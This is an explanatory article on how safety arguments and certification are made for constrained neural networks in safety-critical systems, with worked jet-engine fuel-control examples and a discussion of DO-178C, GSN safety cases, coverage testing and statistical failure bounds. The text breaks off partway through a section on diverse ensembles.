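# Certification Arguments for Constrained Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Systems

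## Neural networks, hazards and safety cases

A certification argument for a neural network is a case made to a regulator or an independent assessor that the network can safely make decisions on which lives depend. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples, and engineers have long been reluctant to give such programs direct control of aircraft, chemical plants or medical equipment. One response is to restrict the network's structure, learning or output so that people can analyse what it will do before relying on it. Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin developed this idea of a constrained network at the University of York in the early 2000s. Their work combined machine learning and safety engineering, two fields that share little vocabulary.

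### What a neural network computes

Take a very small network for the fuel control of a jet engine, with numbers invented for the purpose. It has two inputs, the thrust that the pilot demands ($x_1$) and the temperature of the incoming air ($x_2$), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output $y$ is the fuel flow, where 1 means a fully open valve. Between inputs and output sit two units called hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice of activation is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

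$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + x_2 + 0.1)$$
$$y = 1.5\,h_1 + h_2 + 0.1$$

The hidden neurons form the first layer and the output forms the second. For $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the first neuron gives 0.6. The second neuron's sum is −0.2, so it gives 0, and the fuel flow is $1.5 \times 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.0$. Nine weights and biases determine the whole function. Practical networks have from hundreds to many billions of them, but use the same kind of arithmetic.

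Without the ReLU, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the graph of the output would be a flat plane. Each neuron's ReLU adds a crease to the graph along the straight line in the input space where that neuron switches on. Between the creases, the output follows a linear formula. In this example, the two neurons divide the input space into four regions, and the graph is flat over each.

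Training sets the nine numbers. It starts from more or less arbitrary values and a set of examples, each giving a pair of inputs and the correct fuel flow. Suppose the correct flow for the pair above is 0.8. The squared error is then $(1.0 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$. The training procedure calculates the slope of the error for each weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. For the weight 1.5 the slope is $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. A step of one tenth of that takes the weight to 1.476, which by itself lowers the output to about 0.986. Thousands of such steps over many examples produce the trained network.

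The trained network also gives an answer for inputs that were not among the examples, since the formula accepts any pair of numbers. Giving good answers for these new inputs is called generalisation. It is the main reason for using a network, because engineers turn to one when they have data about the right behaviour but cannot write down a complete rule for it. They usually estimate generalisation by holding back some examples as a test set and measuring the overall error on them. Most networks stop changing when training ends, but the York researchers also wanted networks that keep adjusting in service, so that a controller could follow changes in the engine and its surroundings.

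### From a fault to an accident

A gas turbine compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to drive both the aircraft and its own compressor. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, focuses on the danger of surge, in which violent pulsations of air pass through the engine. A surging engine can lose thrust or destroy itself. Surge is a hazard, meaning a condition of a system that could lead to harm to people, property or the environment. It does not always cause harm, because the crew may have time to recover, especially if the engine surges at cruising height rather than just after take-off.

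A fault is a defect in the system, and a failure mode is a way in which a fault shows itself. Suppose the weight 2 in the small network above has become 20, which is a fault. In the original network, raising the thrust demand from 0.80 to 0.81 adds 3 per cent of full scale to the fuel flow. In the faulty network, the same increase adds 30 per cent, and the output is more than twenty times what the valve can deliver. This one fault produces two failure modes, an output that jumps and an output outside its safe range. Adding too much fuel too quickly raises the pressure behind the compressor and pushes the engine towards surge. Training on poor or patchy data can cause the same problem without any corruption, by leaving the network with weights that fit the recorded examples but give bad outputs between them.

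Kurd and colleagues adopt the definition of risk in the British military's Defence Standard 00-56, which combines how likely an accident is with how bad it would be. On their reading, an argument that a system is safe is mainly an argument that its risk is acceptable. The acceptable level of risk depends on the situation. Engineers track an engine's distance to surge as a percentage called the surge margin, and the engine in their example must keep a margin of 6.6 per cent in expected conditions. If the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision, the required margin can drop to 1 per cent, because the increased risk of surge is then a smaller danger than the collision.

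### Certification and severity

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety requirements that apply to it. A new type of aircraft cannot enter service without a type certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued these certificates in the European Union since 2003, according to its *Aircraft certification*, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them in the United States. EASA's *From idea to the sky* explains that the manufacturer must show that the airframe, engines, control systems and other parts comply, and the agency's experts check this by reviewing documents or witnessing tests. The manufacturer normally has five years to complete this process for a large aircraft.

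How much an authority requires depends on what would happen if the system failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a tolerable average probability per flight hour for four of them. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that software then receives a design assurance level from A to E to match the class. DO-178C, the airborne software guidance that aviation authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept, attaches a list of objectives to each level, covering requirements, design, coding and verification. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the applicant should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level. The counts of objectives below come from Rapita Systems, an avionics software company.

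| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable frequency per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people; crew overloaded | about 1 in 10,000,000 or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less | C | 62 |
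| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra crew workload | about 1 in 1,000 or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E | 0 |

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so it is impractical to show by flying that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it generally considers a probability calculation alone too weak to show that something is "extremely improbable".

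Software is hard to fit into such a table because it does not wear out at a measurable rate, as a valve does. A programming mistake is present from the first day and shows up whenever the input that triggers it arrives. For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Nobody derives the billion-hour figure from the 71 objectives. The correspondence between them rests on professional judgement and a long record of use. Between levels B and A, the tolerable frequency of failure falls a hundredfold while the list of objectives grows by two, although both additions are demanding.

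Other industries use safety integrity levels (SILs) from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. A SIL specifies how dependably a particular safety function must work. One such function is opening a valve within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. SIL 1 requires the function to reduce a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level is ten times as demanding, up to a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. In a worked example from IEC (2022), an unprotected plant would cause a death about once in ten years. A safety function that reduces this risk by a factor of 80, near the top of the SIL 1 range, would make that about once in 800 years.

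According to the same overview, Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems and found that 44 per cent of the primary causes lay in the specification, the statement of what the system was supposed to do. The sample was small and came from chemical and petroleum plant and machinery. But if conventional systems most often go wrong in their specifications, neural networks start at a disadvantage, because engineers choose them when they cannot write a full specification.

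### The safety case and how to read one

A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out why a system is safe enough. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, traces its spread in Europe to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. Each industry already had safety standards, but the operators had not shown that they had thought the dangers through systematically. Regulators responded by moving away from prescriptive codes and asking developers and operators to argue for themselves that their systems were safe enough.

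By Kelly's definition, a safety case must present a clear, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a stated context of use. He insists on "acceptably" because absolute safety is unobtainable, and on "context" because almost anything, even a house-brick, is dangerous in the wrong use. His main complaint about real safety cases is that they obscure the argument. They supply hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it supports the conclusion, and a document that lacks this argument is not a safety case, even if it is titled "Safety Case".

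Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) remedies this by presenting an argument as a diagram. Researchers at York devised it in the early 1990s, and Kelly lists the control systems of Rolls-Royce Trent engines among its uses. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines the symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones. A circle holds a "solution", which is a reference to an item of evidence. A box with rounded ends gives context, such as a definition or a list on which the claim depends. An oval marked A holds an assumption, which is a statement taken as true without support.

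In *Safety Case Notations*, a 2008 NASA working paper, Holloway describes a small diagram in ordinary prose. The top goal is roughly that a control system is acceptably safe, and the context is an agreed definition of "acceptably safe". Two smaller goals support the top goal.

The first is that the developers have removed every identified hazard or made it tolerable. Its context is the list of hazards and the limit for each, and its strategy is to take the three hazards one at a time. For the first hazard, the evidence is a mathematical proof that it cannot occur. The second hazard would be catastrophic, and the evidence is a fault tree, an analysis that works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The tree puts the hazard's probability below its limit of one in a million per year. A second fault tree puts the probability of the third hazard,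 which is less severe, below its limit of one in a thousand per year.

The other supporting goal is that the software was built with the rigour its hazards require. The evidence is the development records, which show level 4 for the main protection system and level 2 for the backup.

This layout helps a reader see which parts of the argument to question. For a diagram of this kind, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests asking whether anyone has shown that levels 4 and 2 are right for these hazards. Another question is whether the list of hazards is complete. The strategy covers only the three identified hazards, so the argument doesn't address a fourth that nobody thought of, however good the proof and the fault trees are. A careful author would put "all credible hazards have been identified" in an oval as an assumption, which a careful assessor would ask the author to justify.

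The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that the notation does not guarantee that an argument is sound. Safety arguments are also not proofs, even when their evidence includes a proof. Holloway calls them inductive, meaning they establish a conclusion only to some level of confidence.

### Advisory and highly dependable roles

How much a safety case must show about a neural network depends on how directly the network's output takes effect. In an advisory role, the network makes a suggestion and a person or another system decides. For example, it might flag a suspicious scan for a doctor or tell mechanics which engine to inspect. In a highly dependable role, the output takes effect with no check in between, so a wrong output can cause a hazard. The fuel controller above would be in this role if its output went straight to the valve.

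A system that only gives advice is still subject to safety requirements. IEC classes decision-support tools as safety-related where wrong results affect safety, and a tired doctor may simply follow the advice. However, the safety case for an advisory system can rely on the judgement of the person who decides. If no person makes the decision, the argument has to be about the network itself.

In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly (2003) observed that industry, medicine and defence were already using neural networks in safety-related work, but seldom in more than an advisory role. They attributed this to the arguments available at the time, because developers could show that a network performed well on a test set but could not show by analysis that they had found and controlled its hazards. The aim of the York work was to move networks from advisory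 to highly dependable roles by constraining them until a safety case could give assurance comparable to that for conventional software. Kurd and Kelly began with a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a neural network is acceptably safe for a specified function, supported by four criteria the network must meet. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied a constrained network of their own design to jet engine control.

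## Why a trained network is hard to certify

Morgan and Austin, at York, described the difficulty well before Kurd and Kelly proposed an answer to it. Their paper *Safety critical neural networks* (1995) complained that engineers had no "rigid" way to specify a network, meaning one not open to misinterpretation. Engineers also could not split a network into useful parts and check each one, as they do with a large program. Morgan and Austin expected existing verification methods to fail because the problems given to networks tended to lack well-defined solutions, although a network is so much simpler than most software that proof might seem fairly easy once a rigid specification existed. They suggested that more complete testing might have to make up for the lack of proof.

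In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive published Lisboa's review, *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks*, which Kurd and Kelly cited as an extensive survey.

### The chain from requirement to test

Suppose a system requirement protects an engine against sudden rises in fuel flow by specifying that the flow shall not rise by more than 5 per cent of full scale in a tenth of a second. A high-level software requirement assigns this limit to the fuel program, which runs ten times a second. A low-level requirement specifies that if the new command exceeds the last one by more than 0.05, the program replaces it with the last one plus 0.05. A programmer turns this rule into two lines of code. A tester then tries a rise of 0.03, which the program should leave alone, and a rise of 0.30, which it should cut to 0.05.

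DO-178C requires developers to record the links between these layers. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how the links run in both directions for level A software. Developers trace every system requirement to software requirements, code and tests, so an assessor can see that nothing is missing. They also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, so the assessor can see that nothing is there without a reason. Code with no requirement counts as extraneous, and the assessor will object to it even if it works correctly.

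Testers write their tests from the requirements, and a code coverage tool records which parts of the code ran. Level C requires tests that run every statement, and level B also requires them to take every decision both ways. Level A adds a check that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a line never ran, the developers have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the line should not exist. The method works because a programmer wrote each branch for a purpose, and a test that enters the branch checks that purpose.

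### Where the links break

In a neural network, traceability first breaks between the system requirement and the detailed rule, because a set of examples replaces most low-level requirements. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), produced by an aerospace group that included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, identifies this as a basic conflict with existing assurance processes, which need explicitly specified behaviour that developers can trace down to the design. Developers can still impose the 5 per cent limit on a network from outside, but they cannot show how that limit became a particular set of weights.

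Tracing backward from a weight to a requirement also fails. In the small fuel network described earlier, the first neuron multiplies the thrust demand by 2. That weight affects the fuel flow wherever the neuron is on, which is half of the input space. It is therefore relevant to every requirement about fuel flow in that half but implements none of them in particular, so nobody can say whether it is extraneous. Kurd and Kelly described ordinary networks as scattering their function incomprehensibly around their weights, and the problem is far worse with millions of weights than with the nine in this example.

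Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Zietsman attributes part of the difficulty of certification to randomness, since many AI systems can give different answers to the same question. This applies to chatbots that pick their words by chance, but not to a fuel controller with fixed weights. A fixed network's errors are as repeatable as any programming mistake, but they are hard to find because no one derived the weights from requirements.

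Coverage, the last link, gives little assurance for a trained network because full coverage is easy to get. The small network takes three lines of code, and any input runs all three. A stricter tester might require each neuron to be both on and off at some point, but two tests are enough for that. Thrust 0.8 with temperature 0.5 gives a fuel flow of 1.0, and thrust 0 with temperature 0.2 gives 0.4.

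Now change two of the numbers in the first neuron, so that it multiplies thrust by 20 and has a bias of −14.9:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 20x_1 - x_2 - 14.9)$$

The altered network gives 1.0 and 0.4 on the same two tests, and its neurons switch on and off as before. But it has the same dangerous jump as the faulty network described earlier, from 1.0 to 1.3 when thrust rises from 0.80 to 0.81. The original and altered networks both pass every test with full coverage, even though the altered one could push the engine into surge.

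Larger networks behave similarly. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs ran all the code of every network tested but activated no more than 34 per cent of the neurons in any of them. The paper proposed neuron coverage, the percentage of neurons activated, as a better measure of how thorough a test set is. High neuron coverage also turned out to be easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports 100 per cent neuron coverage from two inputs on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, because most inputs activate its neurons anyway.

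A coverage measure would still be useful if higher scores went with finding more errors. Testers of ordinary software assume that inputs which run the same code will behave alike, so one can stand for the rest. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) explains that this assumption fails for networks, and cites studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs a network misclassified. A correlation did appear when the test set contained adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. This correlation is of some use to a person looking for weaknesses, but it gives an assessor no reason to treat a high score as evidence of safety in normal service.

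### Data and the operational domain

If examples replace detailed requirements, a gap in the examples is like a missing requirement but harder to notice. Suppose a network is wrong on every engine reading taken in icing conditions and right on all others. It scores 99.9 per cent on a test set of 10,000 readings that includes ten from icing conditions, and 100 per cent on a set that includes none.

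The failure rate also depends on where people use the network. Pai defines the probability of failure as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

A network's probability of failure is $\sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\Pr(x)$, where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network is wrong on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often that input occurs. The first factor depends on the network's weights and the second on its surroundings. If icing makes up one input in a thousand on a southern route and one in ten on a northern route, a network that fails only in icing fails a hundred times as often in the north. Test results therefore need to be reported with the operational domain, which is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and the frequency of each condition within it.

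A network still produces outputs when its inputs fall outside that domain. Suppose a broken sensor sends the small network a temperature of 1.5, on a scale that ends at 1. With thrust at 0.8, the formula returns a fuel flow of 0.9, which looks normal. Ordinary software can also mishandle a bad reading, but aviation guidance treats this weakness as a defect in the requirements, and developers can fix it by specifying what the program should do. For a temperature, a simple range check is enough, but a camera image is much harder to check because nobody has a short rule that separates the images a network can handle from those it cannot.

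### Forgetting

All of this assumes the network has stopped changing. A network that keeps learning in service can start to give wrong answers for inputs it used to handle correctly, because learning a new answer changes weights that many other inputs also use.

In the small network, for example, a thrust of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5 give a fuel flow of 1.0. Suppose service data show that the fuel flow should be 0.8. Training can correct this by lowering only the weight between the first hidden neuron and the output, from 1.5 to about 1.17. But this also lowers the fuel flow at thrust 0.6 and temperature 0.4 from 0.55 to 0.45, so if 0.55 was correct, the correction has introduced a new error. Real training changes all the weights at once, which makes the side effects harder to predict.

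Forgetting is worse for a safety case than an ordinary loss of accuracy, because after an update the test results describe an earlier version of the network. Kurd and Kelly treated forgetting as a safety problem for this reason. They mentioned the obvious remedy of allowing learning only during development, but the network then can't adapt as the engine changes, and this ability was what made networks attractive to them. Industry has so far accepted that loss. AVSI concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not learn after they enter service.

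### How far testing can go

Morgan and Austin hoped that more complete testing might make up for missing specifications. There is a limit to how much it can do, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, with each hour independent of the others. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of $\lambda$ at which such a clean record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

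$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, $n$ must be about 3 billion hours. The table applies the same rule to the FAA's tolerable frequencies.

| Failure condition | Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 1,000 systems in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
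| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

These figures assume no failures. One failure raises the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers retrain the network to remove the cause, they have a new network and must start testing again. Simulators can run faster than real time, but simulated hours count only if storms, worn sensors and odd pilot behaviour occur in the simulator about as often as in real service.

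No one has tested conventional software for 3 billion hours either. Aviation guidance deliberately sets no failure rates for software, as Pai notes, and relies on development assurance instead. This approach suits conventional software better than it suits networks, because developers of ordinary code can rely on the chain from requirement to test when they can't run enough hours of testing. If that chain is broken, they have to rely on testing more than they ever did before.

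### What statistics can still support

Statistics can provide much of that evidence for the more lenient targets in the table. Pai analyses a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. A failure is minor because the pilots are still looking out of the window, so the target for the whole alert is one failure in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this allowance among the parts of the system, Pai lets the network miss one sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

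The network examines twelve images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. So a failure takes seven or more misses. If the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of that is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,0.1^i\,0.9^{12-i} \approx 0.00005$$

This is a quarter of the allowance. The system would use up all of it if the network missed 12.4 per cent of images. Pai then calculates that 26,393 test images are enough to measure the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10 and 12.4 per cent, with at most one chance in a thousand of a larger error. A test set of that size is easily feasible.

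The weak point is the assumption that the frames are independent. Twelve frames from one video show the same sign in the same light, and glare that hides it in the first frame will probably hide it in the others. If a miss in one frame always meant a miss in all twelve, the system would miss 10 per cent of signs, 500 times the allowance. Pai accepts that the frames are not independent and uses the assumption only to set the requirement, so the finished system needs testing on realistic sequences. By the rule above, about 15,000 separate encounters with a sign and no misses would support the target directly.

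For stricter targets, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes counting what engineers already know before testing begins. Engineers first use evidence from development to justify a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the network fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. They then update this belief as the network runs without failing. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require a full curve showing how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and an optimistic curve could produce a dangerously optimistic answer. The framework instead assumes the worst curve that fits the limited belief.

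Say engineers hold a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and want to show that it is at most some larger figure $p$. In the worst case, the favourable part of their belief sits exactly at $\varepsilon$ and all the rest sits just above $p$. After $n$ demands without failure, their confidence is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

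If engineers start with 90 per cent confidence that a system fails at most once per 10,000 demands, they need about 2,700 failure-free demands to become 99 per cent confident that it fails at most once per 1,000. Without any prior belief, they would need about 4,600. This saving does not change the scale of the problem. If they start with 90 per cent confidence in at most one failure per 10 billion demands, they still need about 2.7 billion failure-free demands to become 99 per cent confident in at most one per billion. At such low failure rates, nearly all the confidence has to be established before this testing begins.

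That first step is also the least developed. Zhao and colleagues show how formal verification, a mathematical proof about a set of inputs, might supply the starting belief. If a tool proves that the network's answer stays the same in a small neighbourhood around each known example, then errors can occur only outside these neighbourhoods. This assumes that the tool is correct and that the right answer never changes within a neighbourhood. They leave open how to turn other development work into a number, and expect to need expert judgement. The second step requires a network that does not change, independent demands and stable operating conditions. Their numerical examples go down to one failure in 10,000 demands, but these figures are illustrative and were not measured on a real system.

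*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme that targets one failure in a billion hours. A public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests the network by sampling with a tool called RoMA. RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly disturbed copies and, for each copy, records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would misclassify a disturbed copy. A companion tool averages the results over many starting images and adds a margin for sampling error.

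The scheme assumes that the samples are representative, that inputs stay within the agreed range, and that the scores follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores often fail the bell-curve test when the disturbances are typing errors in a language model's input. Even when the scores pass, the calculated rate of rare failures depends on the shape of the curve where there is no data. A one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, while a thousand samples seldom reach much beyond three. Levy and Perl concede that a narrow group of dangerous inputs could lie unseen in that region. Because the sampling starts from images that the network gets right, someone has to count its mistakes on undisturbed images separately.

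The evidence so far is much coarser than the target. On networks of 300 neurons for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations. That is a good result for an estimate of ordinary robustness, but an error of 1 per cent is ten million times larger than one in a billion. The margin for sampling error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, the same formula behind Pai's 26,393 images:

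$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the margin and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. A margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence requires about 2.6 billion billion starting images. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than eighty years. The inequality is known to be pessimistic, and a sharper one would require fewer images. Levy and Perl's worked case of an automatic braking system for cars describes the procedure but does not report a failure rate that any network achieved.

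According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), aviation developers have shown that machine learning can fit conventional assurance processes up to level C, about the middle of the severity scale, for selected functions, including the recognition of runway signs. Standard verification methods are not enough for levels A and B. A literature review cited in the paper found no single method sufficient at every level, because formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the network's design each meet only some of the certification objectives.

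## Arguing from the process and arguing from the product

A process-based argument for a network's safety rests on how the network was developed, while a product-based argument rests on properties of the finished network. Aviation's development assurance relies mainly on process, but the York researchers wanted arguments about neural networks to rely mainly on the product.

The small fuel network can illustrate both. A process-based argument for it might go like this:

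1. An approved standard lists the development steps for software whose failure would be this severe.
2. The developers followed every step. Qualified staff reviewed the training data, trained the network, ran the required tests and kept records.
3. Software developed by these steps is safe enough for this severity.
4. Therefore the network is safe enough.

A product-based argument has to start from a particular hazard. Suppose the hazard is that the engine's flame goes out for lack of fuel, and engineers have found that this happens only when the flow drops below 8 per cent of full scale:

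1. The flame can go out for lack of fuel only if the flow is below 0.08.
2. The network calculates the flow as $y = 1.5\,h_1 + h_2 + 0.1$.
3. Neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ is ever negative, because the ReLU replaces negative sums with zero.
4. So $y$ is at least 0.1, whatever the inputs.
5. The valve delivers the flow that the network commands.
6. Therefore the network cannot put out the flame by starving the engine.

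The floor of 0.1 holds even when a broken sensor sends a temperature of 1.5, but the argument covers only one hazard. The altered network described earlier, which multiplies thrust by 20 and could push the engine into surge, has the same floor. Ruling out surge requires a separate argument about how steeply the fuel flow can rise. At a steady temperature, the flow in the original network rises by at most 1.5 × 2 = 3 times the rise in thrust demand, compared with up to 1.5 × 20 = 30 times in the altered network.

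The process-based argument covers every hazard at once, but it leads to the same conclusion for both networks, because one team could have produced either by following the same steps, and both pass the same two tests with full coverage.

Product claims can also concern more complicated behaviour. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2018), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues aimed to guarantee that a motorway-driving network could never suggest moving right while another vehicle was there.

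### The York case against process evidence

In 1996 Bedford, Morgan and Austin drew up requirements for a standard to certify neural networks in safety-critical applications. Austin later joined Kurd and Kelly in criticising these requirements for relying too much on process. Many of the requirements dealt with managing the team and writing the code, including the use of formal methods. Formal methods can show that a program computes its weighted sums correctly, but the program may still use an unsafe weight, such as 20 where 2 would be safe. Kurd, Kelly and Austin objected that the requirements did not make clear how any of this made the network's behaviour safer. An assessor could confirm that the developers had met every requirement without learning which hazard they had removed.

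The same objection applies to ordinary software. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a "large inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a required failure rate. They quote Redmill, who observed that the processes prescribed for each safety integrity level come from value judgements about what developers ought to do. They also quote McDermid, who thought the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding processes produce software that fails less often, though he acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive.

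Better evidence is hard to get. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly point out in *Software Safety Arguments* (2002) that investigators have trouble detecting software failures in accidents and that failure data are commercially sensitive. So nobody has shown that the prescribed steps don't work, either. But a developer who relies on them has to give some reason to think they work, and in the argument above their effectiveness is only a premise.

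Kurd, Kelly and Austin cited Weaver and colleagues' paper for the view that process evidence is weak, but the paper gives process evidence a definite role. It sorts evidence by what it contributes. For a claim that a program always finishes on time, a calculation of its longest possible running time is direct evidence. Records showing that competent people did the calculation on the delivered version are backing evidence. If the direct evidence is not enough, a good service history for the system can reinforce the claim.

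Kurd, Kelly and Austin went further and wrote that standards were moving towards excluding process arguments. That prediction has not held up well, since ED-324, aviation's standard for machine learning, is again mainly about process. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, called it sensible to combine standards compliance with an explicit assurance case. An assurance case is broader than a safety case and can also cover qualities such as security.

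### Checking both in practice

In the 1990s, Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses safety and quality, tried combining the two kinds of argument. Nabney, Paven and colleagues wrote guidelines in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (1997) for an assessor to check both that developers had worked in a controlled, planned way and that the network had passed its tests and met its specification. They considered neither check sufficient alone.

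They tried the guidelines on Questar, a system that reads a sleeping patient's brain waves and scores wakefulness every second. It analyses a night of sleep in ten seconds, while an expert would take about an hour. The assessors praised the testing, which included comparisons with expert scoring on 7,200 samples. On the process side, they found that the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project. On the product side, they noted that Questar tended to class unfamiliar data as wakefulness and had no monitor to detect such data.

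The product finding is more useful to a safety case because it identifies a particular wrong output and the conditions that produce it. A doctor could be warned, or an engineer could add a monitor. The late targets matter because developers who set a target after seeing their results can choose one that the system already meets, and nothing in the finished system would reveal this.

The other case was an early prototype for setting ignition timing and fuel injection in engines. The assessors had difficulty tracing its design features back to the specification. The developers had also assumed, without checking, that measurement noise followed a bell curve of constant width.

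Nabney and colleagues thought formal proof was generally impractical for neural network applications. They expected assessment to be statistical because people find a network's weights hard to interpret. They saw this as a possible advantage, since safety cases usually set limits on the probability of failure. Statistical assessment suits a diagnostic aid like Questar, but for a catastrophic failure condition in aviation it would require the 3 billion failure-free hours calculated earlier.

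### Reading the network and probing it

Evidence about the product can come from tests or from analysis, a division that Kurd and Kelly took from the British military's Defence Standard 00-55. A test shows what the network did on the inputs tested. Analysis examines how the network works, and can cover every input in a set. The floor of 0.1 is analytical evidence, because nobody had to run the network to establish it. Kurd and Kelly held that a highly critical application needs both kinds of evidence.

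They also distinguished two ways of studying a trained network, using terms from research on extracting rules from networks. Decompositional analysis examines the network's parts, such as its neurons and weights. Pedagogical analysis treats the network as a black box and compares its inputs with its outputs. Sensitivity analysis, for example, measures how much the output changes after a slight change to one input.

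In the altered fuel network, the first neuron stays off until thrust reaches about 0.75, so sensitivity analysis at lower thrusts finds nothing steep. Testing enough thrusts could reveal the dangerous jump, but this gets much harder for a network with hundreds of inputs. An engineer who can read the weights can find the jump by multiplying 20 by 1.5.

Reading the weights also shows which ones matter to a hazard. Only three of the network's nine parameters affect the argument about the engine's flame. The two output weights must not be negative, and the final bias must be at least 0.08. If those limits hold, training could give the other six parameters any values without starving the engine. A learning procedure that enforced the limits would therefore preserve the guarantee while the network continued to learn, which is what the York researchers wanted from a constraint.

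Weaver and colleagues recommended judging coverage by whether analysts had examined every possible cause of a particular hazard. They thought measuring how much code the tests exercised had limited value in a safety case.

Kurd and Kelly hoped for more than this arithmetic. They suggested networks in which each parameter would correspond to a meaningful description of the function, so that people could understand the behaviour and look for hazards in it. The argument about the flame works without anyone knowing what the first hidden neuron represents. But a proof of this kind helps only with hazards that someone has already identified, whereas meaningful parameters might help people find new ones.

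### Why diverse ensembles did not provide an argument

An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same job, with their outputs combined by a vote or an average. Developers make the members diverse by using different training sets or learning algorithms, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Suppose three networks each give the wrong answer on 1 per cent of inputs, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

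$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

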